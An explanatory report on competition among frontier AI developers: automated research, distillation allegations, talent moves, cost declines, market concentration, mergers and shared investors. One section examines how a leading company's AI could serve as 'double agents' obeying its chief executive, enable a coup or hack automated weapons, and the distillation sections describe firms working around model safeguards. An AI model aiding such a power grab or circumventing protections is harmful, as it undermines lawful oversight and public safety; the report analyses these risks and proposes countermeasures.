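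More researchers do not speed up progress proportionally, because experiments take time. Suppose half of a research project's time is spent waiting for training runs and tests to finish. If AI did the rest ten times as fast, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast, and even instantaneous AI researchers could only double its speed. If waiting took up a fifth of the time, the same tenfold improvement would make the project 3.6 times as fast, and the maximum would be five times as fast.

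Compute also limits a leader's progress, because chips that are running AI researchers can't be used to run experiments, train the next model or serve customers. A leader with a million AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas might not get far ahead of a rival with fewer researchers and more chips.

Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much work as the previous one. If each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as productive, the next doubling takes three-quarters as long, and progress keeps accelerating. If it makes them only 1.3 times as productive, each doubling takes longer than the last, even when research is fully automated. Much of the disagreement about a runaway leader is about which case is closer to the truth.

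AISI's successive estimates indicate that progress in cyber ability has sped up, but larger budgets and more chips might explain this as much as AI's help with research does. Anthropic and OpenAI also both beat AISI's trend in the same month, whereas a runaway leader would have done so alone. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration, the amount needed to move from the G = 10 column to the G = 100 column.

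Epoch tested AI models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models did well on coding and data analysis when the instructions were clear, but did worse when they had to design informative experiments and interpret the results. Those are the parts of research that a fully automated laboratory would most need to get right. Models have been improving quickly in related areas, though, so the result is better evidence about late 2026 than about 2028.

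### Could a leading company overpower a state?

Planned Obsolescence argues that one company's lead in AI could become decisive. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, institutions will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, for instance to patch software faster than attackers can find flaws in it. If one company's AI became much better than its rivals', the police and the armed forces would come to depend on that company. If its systems then followed the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, they would in effect be double agents within the government. Planned Obsolescence suggests that if the company instead kept its best AI for its own weapons research, the results could plausibly threaten the American military.

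Forethought adds that AI could do such weapons research without human workers who might alert the authorities. It also says that if the coup took place in the country with the best AI, the new rulers might dominate other states by stopping them from developing powerful AI, by building weapons that upset the military balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, or by growing their economy faster than the rest of the world for a long time.

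A lead is decisive only if its holder can turn it into force before others catch up or step in. For weapons that need factories, a lead of a few months is probably too short. The developer must still obtain materials, build the factories, test prototypes and produce the weapon in quantity, and much of that work is limited by the speed of machinery. Suppose a company four months ahead develops AI that can design a decisive weapon, but needs eighteen months to build enough of them. Its nearest rival will have equally capable AI fourteen months before the arsenal is ready. Better AI could shorten the building time, but it would have to do so by a great deal for such a short lead to be decisive.

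Hacking is a more worrying route because it needs no factories. If a state already has armed robots or automated weapons, an attacker could in principle take them over within days. The follower would then reach the same capability too late, and the size of the gap on the day of the attack would matter most. The largest measured gaps are therefore concerning, because they include skills such as taking full control of a target computer.

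Current evidence does not show that such an attack would work against an army, though. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the institute says its results do not show how models would perform against defended systems. A developer half a year behind the leader can also do damage. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A company planning a cyberattack would have to expect retaliation from people with weaker models, and the software in its own data centres may have flaws too.

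Most force and resources are also outside AI companies' control. A government can send soldiers or police to a data centre, or have its electricity cut off, even if the government's own AI is no better than the company's. This is a serious obstacle for any company, particularly early on, while its AI still runs on chips in a few known places. Rival companies would have an interest in raising the alarm. But a government must notice the danger before it can respond, and it would see few signs of it if the company kept its best model to itself. If officials already relied on that company's AI to analyse intelligence and advise them, they might be even slower to act.

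Keeping several companies at the same level would make these scenarios less likely, but Planned Obsolescence argues that such a balance is hard to engineer and that a closer race leaves each company less time to make sure its AI is under control. It therefore favors two rules that do not depend on the size of the gap. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise.

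## How followers catch up with the leader

Followers have stayed within months of the leader partly because they do not have to repeat all of its work. They can train on its models' answers, hire people who built those models, read what other developers publish, and wait for the cost of a given capability to fall. A leader that wanted to keep followers from catching up would have to counter all of these, and it has much more control over some than others.

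### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, using the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. The student's developer gives the teacher many tasks, keeps the good answers, and adjusts the student's parameters until it tends to produce similar ones. Worked solutions are more useful than bare answers because the student also learns the intermediate steps. The teacher can also grade answers, which provides the scores a model needs for trial-and-error training. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide.

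Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers. Distillation also suits a company that is short of chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team could have an American model answer a difficult question once and then keep using the answer for training, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

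Early attempts to train models on a stronger model's answers copied its style better than its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training answers did not cover.

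Copying a stronger model's reasoning can improve a model much more than trial-and-error training. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) compared the two methods on the same mid-sized model. Trial-and-error training brought it to 47% on a mathematics competition, while training on solutions written by the much larger R1 brought it to 72.6%. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

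Reuters reached a similar view after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It found that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to Khaleej Times. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also wrote in April that distilled copies fall short of the originals.

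Anthropic thinks distillation can improve a student model in subjects beyond those copied. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it wrote that its own research found distillation could help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about either, but it gave no figures for the effect. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over, so a distilled model may do things the original would refuse.

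### What the American companies allege

In its first detailed accusations, published in February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Claude is not available in China, and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to train competing models. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and reported much larger numbers.

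| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---:|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no total given |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

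The seventh company, SenseTime, had allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

These figures are not counts of training examples. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. It thought Moonshot had saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. The figures are good evidence of how much these companies wanted Claude's output, if Anthropic has attributed the accounts correctly, but weak evidence of how much that output improved their models.

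In a February memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and reported new methods of evading OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). It later disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

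The US government has gone further than the companies. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). CyberScoop reported that the agencies considered distillation the core of the six firms' development strategy.

Moonshot disputes Kratsios's claim that it distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. It told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, VOA reported. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers also questioned the claim, citing a lack of evidence for distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

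Other accused companies have said less. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations by late February, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter in June, and Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about it. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

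Both sides have an interest in how much of the catching up is attributed to distillation. Anthropic cites distillation as a reason for the export controls it supports, which keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. Those developers would prefer investors and customers to credit their engineers. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large American AI companies, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* repeats that estimate in arguing for a joint defence. But Chinese developers also improved their own methods in those years, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much each contributed.

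### Cutting off the teacher

A developer can train a student model only from a teacher model it can access. MiniMax seems to have understood this. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic has tried to make such access harder. It runs software that looks for signs of large-scale extraction, traces groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, and asks suspicious users to prove their identity. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes copied answers less useful for training.

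These measures have had some success. Anthropic observed Zhipu trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and giving up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. But Zhipu's employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's best model, because they judged those models' protections to be weaker. One company's defences therefore did little to stop Zhipu from finding a model to learn from.

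A large grey market also makes distillation hard to prevent. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes intermediaries who sell access to Claude in China for as much as 70–90% below the official price. They serve students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, and some sell records of their customers' conversations for training. Uren expects these businesses to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. American export controls on Mythos and Fable came close to a ban for 18 days in June. Uren thinks they probably would have prevented distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

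The US government has mostly threatened action. In April it promised to share information with companies and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, would be "on the table". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had put no company on the list for distillation by mid-October. Uren says the government held back to avoid damaging relations with China.

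Withholding the model from general release is much more effective. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is publicly available. It may have missed an attempt made through one of its partners, but a small group of known customers is far easier to monitor than the general public.

Withholding a model to prevent distillation does not help much while several leaders have comparable models. Just Security points out that access to any one of them could be enough for a Chinese developer, so the American companies would have to limit their releases together. Competition among the leaders thus helps keep followers supplied with models to distill, since each leader loses customers if it withholds a model while the others sell theirs. A developer with no equal could end distillation of its best model on its own, just when others most needed to catch up.

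### People who change employers

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce nearly all clauses that bar employees from joining a competitor. The rule dates from 1872, and since 2024 it has also applied to clauses signed in other states. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, Gilson (1999) argued that the rule helped Silicon Valley's technology companies overtake those around Boston, because engineers could take what they had learned to other firms.

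An engineer who joins a rival may not take documents or disclose trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to obtain such secrets. OpenAI denied this. But it is hard to stop people from using their judgement. Someone who has spent a year on a training run knows which ideas failed, and can save a new employer months of experiments without sharing any code.

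Developers compete to hire people with this knowledge. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired several OpenAI staff, including Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, who became chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left OpenAI and helped found a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, then returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

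The available data suggest that employees do not spread evenly across companies. The *State of Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, used employment records to track moves between AI developers. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. About 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Mobility helps a follower only if people are willing to join it, and a company with a commanding lead might gain more knowledge from new hires than it lost through departures.

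Meta's experience is also a reason not to expect too much from recruits. More than a year after its hiring campaign, none of its models ranked in the top five on Epoch's index. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with few people from the American laboratories. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

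The leader can slow departures even where the law favours employees. It can pay people to stay, or divide a project so that few of them understand the whole. Outside California, it may also be able to use contracts that restrict where employees work next. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such clauses to keep some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while it continued to pay them. Most leads in this industry are shorter than a year.

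### What developers still publish

The leading developers used to explain their models in detail. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) gave GPT-3's number of parameters, the mixture of its training data and the compute used.

OpenAI ended that practice with GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic. Sutskever had proposed in 2016 that OpenAI share less science as it got closer to building AI, and by 2025 the industry had largely done the same.

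Disclosure has continued to decline on at least one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on how much they revealed about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. The 2025 index used revised questions, so part of the drop may reflect a harder test. Companies now publish long reports on their models' abilities and dangers, but these reports are of little help to someone who wants to build a model.

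Open-weight developers reveal much more. Anyone who downloads such a model can examine its architecture and train it further. The developer usually also publishes a paper on its methods, but rarely releases the training data. Other companies can also use the model's outputs to train their own models. The developer cannot take the model back from those who have downloaded it.

DeepSeek's R1 had a particularly large effect because DeepSeek explained something that OpenAI had kept secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasoned at length before answering, but it concealed the full reasoning and gave only a general account of the training. Four months later DeepSeek published a model with comparable results in mathematics and programming, and described how to train such a model. Competitors had already learned from OpenAI's announcement that large-scale trial-and-error training was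 worth trying, so even without the details they could avoid spending money on methods that did not work.

However, open-weight models mostly come from followers. They help a company two years behind the leader get within six months, but they contain the leader's latest methods only if their developers discovered those methods themselves.

### Waiting for costs to fall

A follower can also reach the leader's level later for less money. Engineers find better training methods, prepare better data and waste fewer calculations, so the same capability needs less compute each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from more than 200 model evaluations that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). Another paper from Epoch, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), used many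 benchmarks at once and found somewhat faster progress, though broadly in line with the earlier work.

A much higher estimate came in the same month from Aaron Scher, of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. He argued that the requirement for catching up might be falling sixtyfold each year. He presented this as a quick analysis, so it deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

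The difference between these estimates greatly affects how long a poorer developer must wait to match the leader's capability. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of a each year, and the follower can buy a fraction f of the compute the leader used, the wait is 12 × ln(1/f) / ln(a) months.

| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Wait if the requirement halves every 8 months | Wait if it falls 60-fold a year |
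|---|---:|---:|
| One half | 8 months | 2 months |
| One tenth | 27 months | 7 months |
| One hundredth | 53 months | 13 months |

This calculation holds the follower's compute constant. If it tripled every year, a follower that started with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait about 13 months instead of 27 at the slower rate.

At the slower rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could not have stayed four to seven months behind through efficiency gains alone. Either the good followers have had more than a tenth of the leader's compute, or the true rate is higher, or distillation has helped them. The last two explanations overlap, because if a small model did well by training on a large model's answers, its low training cost is due partly to the large model and partly to better engineering. The measured cost of catching up could then fall more slowly if the large model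 became unavailable.

Distillation also does not replace the large first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation would mainly affect the smaller updates that Chinese companies release between flagships, while limits on overseas computing would affect the flagships. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

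### Whether a company that catches up can act as a check

If the leader stops releasing new models in January, its rivals can keep distilling the January model for as long as customers have access to it, but by July the leader will have made six months of progress that nobody outside has seen. If it then uses its newest system to attack computer networks, a good copy of the old one may not be enough to stop it. Developers that depend heavily on distillation would be the first to fall behind, so their high scores today overstate how well they could respond to a leader that had stopped releasing new models.

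The strongest competitors do not need to copy the leader's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for instance, appeared in the same month as the restricted Mythos Preview and matched one version of it on AISI's simulated network attack. OpenAI could hardly have copied a restricted model and trained its own in so little time. The two companies almost certainly developed similar abilities in parallel, with similar amounts of compute, the same published ideas and staff who had often worked with one another. DeepSeek's R1 is a partial example, though OpenAI's allegation of distillation makes DeepSeek's independence harder to judge.

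That reply is fairly convincing for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but much less so for a company with a tenth of their compute. Rediscovering a secret method requires running many experiments, most of which fail, and then training a large model with whatever works. Counting every company that scores well on public tests would therefore exaggerate how many could keep up without the leader's help.

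Even the strongest competitors might find it harder to catch up if AI systems did most of the research. Today hundreds of people may know about an important improvement, and some of them will change jobs within a year. If the leader's AI made the same discovery, perhaps only a handful of employees would understand it, and the leader could afford to pay them generously to stay.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the leader. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue that it may need for chips, and competitors can win over customers who want something better. If it stops releasing models, outsiders will notice. It could reduce both problems by selling a weaker version and keeping the strong one for internal use.

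## Whether the market can support several frontier developers

A developer needs a lot of money to match a secretive leader without copying it, and it can keep competing only while customers, investors or a rich parent company provide that money. The costs of AI may mean that the market can support very few such developers.

### Why one supplier can be the cheapest

A natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several, tends to arise when a product is expensive to create and cheap to copy. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, answering requests costs $1 per million tokens, and customers want 10 billion batches of a million tokens. A single supplier spends $20 billion, or $2 a batch. If two suppliers split the customers, each must pay to train its own model, and the average cost rises to $3. With four suppliers it is $5. In general, n equal suppliers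 have an average cost of c + nF/Q, where F is the cost of training, c the cost of serving one batch and Q the total number of batches. The supplier with the most customers can undercut the others, take their customers and lower its average cost again.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) applied this reasoning to AI when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, partly because one model can plan holidays, check code and do many other jobs with only small adjustments. They noted that a single producer would minimise costs, since companies training large models for the same tasks duplicate one another's spending, but would also have substantial market power. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where training is cheaper and more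 engineers know how to do it.

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, examined this question in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*. It drew up general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapted them to how developers produce AI models, and applied them to the market for pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. The choice of market matters because thousands of companies could sell AI applications even if only one company trained the underlying model.

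The cost of serving customers weakens the case for natural monopoly. Every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity, unlike a copy of ordinary software. If serving a batch cost $9 instead of $1 in the example above, the average cost would be $10 with one supplier and $11 with two. Splitting the market would then raise costs by 10% instead of 50%. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so serving could make up most of developers' costs if training budgets don't grow just as quickly.

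User data could instead concentrate the market, if a popular model learns from its users and so attracts more of them. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, the market tips towards monopoly when such data improve a model strongly enough relative to how quickly the data lose their value. Korinek and Vipra are less worried about this effect in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the revised version of their earlier paper. They point out that user data are not the main source of improvement, and cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can even benefit if extra data soon stop helping much.

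### How many training budgets customers can pay for

A market can support several firms even if a single firm could serve it at lower total cost. Each firm needs its share of the market's profit to cover the cost of training its own models.

Suppose frontier developers together earn $35 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Three equal developers would receive about $11.7 billion each and make a small profit. If a fourth joined, each would receive $8.75 billion and lose money, so one would eventually have to leave.

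If the cost of staying at the frontier doubled to $20 billion, two developers would receive $17.5 billion each, which is too little to cover it. The market could then support only one. If the profit available also doubled, to $70 billion, the market could again support three.

The example overstates the profit that developers would share, because it assumes that new competitors leave prices unchanged. In practice, new competitors push prices down.

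Training costs have been growing quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. Such estimates exclude earlier trial runs. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that the cost of a frontier run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. This scenario relies on assumed growth rates, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

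If training budgets grew 2.4-fold each year while the available profit only doubled, the number of developers the market could support would fall by a sixth each year. A market that could support six developers would support only three after about four years. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether training costs or expected profits would rise faster. OpenAI and Anthropic, with compute commitments in the hundreds of billions of dollars, are betting that profits will.

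Some developers do not need to make a profit on AI. Google has its advertising business, Alibaba has online shopping, and Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising on social media. Such companies can stay at the frontier for years while losing money on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business and would need patient investors to do the same. The example's limit of three therefore applies only to developers that cover their costs with AI revenue, and there could be more than three for as long as somebody covers the losses.

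### What has happened since 2023

The monopoly that seemed possible in 2023 did not form. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. In side-by-side comparisons, users preferred answers from OpenAI's best model to answers from Google's only about 55% of the time. xAI had entered the top three 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

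The number of developers has grown further since then. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers at what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually stays there for only a few months.

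The economic frontier consists of the best models available at each price, so a cheap model of middling ability can be on it. Having eight developers at this frontier is good for customers, but it does not mean that eight can train the most capable systems. The OECD describes the market as highly oligopolistic, with high entry costs, and expects the risks to competition to intensify.

Customers can also spread their business among several suppliers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes software that can send each request from a company's applications to a different developer's model. This makes it easier to leave a supplier that raises its prices. The paper warns that many businesses still depend on one supplier because they have built their tools and stored their data around its models.

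*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and argues that AI will end up resembling the electricity grid, with several providers, near-commodity prices, and most of the value going to users. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because although power stations can compete, the wires that carry their electricity are a natural monopoly. It is also unclear who would pay for a $20 billion training run if AI sells at commodity prices.

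Falling prices are ambiguous evidence about whether the market can support several frontier developers. Developers may have found cheaper ways to serve customers, which leaves more money for training, or developers with very similar products may be undercutting one another. In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, firms undercut one another until the price only just covers the cost of serving customers, leaving nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 was close to this. They compared it to the early years of digital platforms, when many companies competed at a loss, hoping to be among the few survivors, and most eventually disappeared.

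Open-weight models add to this pressure. Any company that can host them can sell access cheaply, which reduces what frontier developers can charge. Open-weight models make AI available to many people, but they could also make it harder for a third or fourth developer to finance the next frontier model.

### What the concentration figures count

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), calculated by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal-sized firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

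Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the index to argue that AI models are the least concentrated part of the AI supply chain, and that chips and minerals deserve more attention. He reports three quite different figures for models:

| What the index measures | Score | Equivalent number of equal shares |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developers, by frontier models released in 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
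| Providers, by use on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Countries, by frontier models released in 2026, to July | about 5,539 | 2 |

The score of 490 comes from counting released models, so a flagship that cost a billion dollars counts the same as a much cheaper model. Developers can also raise their share by releasing more versions. Twenty equal developers would be very reassuring if each could train a model as good as the leader's, but the score doesn't measure whether they can.

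Suppose 20 companies release one model each. Measured by models released, each company has a 5% share, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is 500. If three of these companies each have 30% of the compute used for training and the other 17 divide the remaining 10%, the index measured by compute is about 2,700, close to what four equal firms would produce. Only the compute measure gives an idea of how many companies could train the next frontier model.

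*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* forecasts that the cost of matching the previous frontier will fall from tens of millions of dollars to a few million, and that the frontier itself will become more expensive. Many more companies could then release respectable models while fewer train the best ones.

The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models received about 66% of its traffic in July 2026, so entry by Chinese developers has given customers more choice. However, OpenRouter's data excludes people who use ChatGPT directly, and Akimitsu cautions that one platform does not cover the whole market. Earlier revenue figures suggested a much more concentrated market. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's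 models, together had 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. If they count as one supplier, the index was at least 4,800.

The country figure is less certain than it looks, because it covers only 23 models released in part of a year. But the direction is plausible, since Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the 2025 sample and American ones released 68. If governments can give orders to the developers in their countries, twenty developers in two countries are far less independent than twenty in twenty countries.

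Epoch's index is a better guide than any of these counts to the narrower question of who can train at the frontier. Its top five models come from three companies. The market evidently supports three frontier developers for now, and a handful of well-funded companies are close behind. Nobody outside these companies can tell how much of this depends on investors' willingness to wait for profits.

### The deals of 2026

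Three large acquisitions changed the industry in 2026 without removing a frontier developer.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI put the developer inside a large company with other sources of revenue, which if anything made xAI more likely to survive. Musk already controlled both companies, so the number of people who decide independently how to use a frontier model stayed the same.

SpaceX also bought Cursor, whose code editor lets programmers choose among models from several developers. OpenAI responded in August by announcing plans to end Cursor's access to its models. Its reluctance to supply a competitor's product is understandable, but ending access gives programmers who use Cursor less choice. Software like this makes switching easy only while developers agree to supply their models.

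In September Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, where many smaller developers distribute their open-weight models. Nvidia also makes its own models, so it will own an important distribution channel for its competitors.

The last two deals fit a concern in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), which argues that large technology companies' control of computing power, data, models and distribution lets them decide which smaller companies succeed. A newcomer may have a good model and still fail because it cannot reach customers.

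### What merger law can prevent

American law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must report large deals to the government and wait before completing them. If the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objects, it can ask a court to stop the deal.

A merger between two of the three leading developers would be the clearest case of a merger that US antitrust agencies presume to be harmful. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume harm if a merger leaves the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. When two firms with shares of a and b percent merge, the index rises by 2ab. In a market of four equal firms, a merger of two would raise it by 1,250 points, from 2,500 to 3,750.

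The outcome depends on how the agencies define the market. On OpenRouter, the largest provider had 19% of use and every other provider had less than 16%. A merger of the two largest would add at most 608 points and leave the index below 1,800. The guidelines' separate test for merged firms with more than 30% of a market might still apply, but the companies could defend the merger more easily than if the market consisted only of frontier models.

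Deals between a developer and a supplier or distributor are harder to challenge, because they do not reduce the number of developers. The government has to show that the merged company could harm competition in some other way, for example by denying rivals something they need.

Companies can also get most of what they want from a smaller developer without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy" and think the rising cost of frontier models helped cause them. American merger-reporting rules apply to purchases of shares and assets, so a deal consisting of job offers and a non-exclusive licence may not have to be reported. Employees' freedom to change employers helps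 followers catch up, but it also lets a large company hire away most of a smaller developer's staff.

Authorities can still investigate such deals. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but cleared it. Undoing a deal later is difficult because the staff have already taken what they know to their new employer.

Merger law does not stop a developer from outgrowing its competitors. Other parts of antitrust law can restrain a monopolist that excludes rivals, and the remedies can be far-reaching. In 1956 a settlement required AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, to license its patents for free, which Corrigan credits with helping new companies turn AT&T's inventions into products. But the settlement came seven years after the government sued, and a similar delay in AI would last through many generations of models.

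Regulators cannot make a company keep training frontier models at a loss. If a developer is about to fail and has no other reasonable buyer, the law may allow a competitor to acquire it. A developer could also stop competing at the frontier and build its products on another company's model, as Apple is doing with Gemini, and regulators would have no merger to block.

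## Investors and partners that rival developers share

Developers that remain separate companies can still share owners. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic while competing with it. If such investors could direct the companies they partly own, the developers would not be deciding independently whether to resist a bid for power.

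### Who holds what

Microsoft has the largest known outside stake in any of the three leading developers. It held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025, a stake worth $135 billion according to Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) put the stake at 24% by September 2026. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI that quarter, almost 11% of Microsoft's sales. Those agreements reportedly entitle it to a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, though neither company has confirmed the share.

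Amazon and Nvidia invested in OpenAI's most recent large funding round, which raised $122 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, and SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that the company will not list its shares before 2027, so most of what outsiders know about its shareholders comes from the investors.

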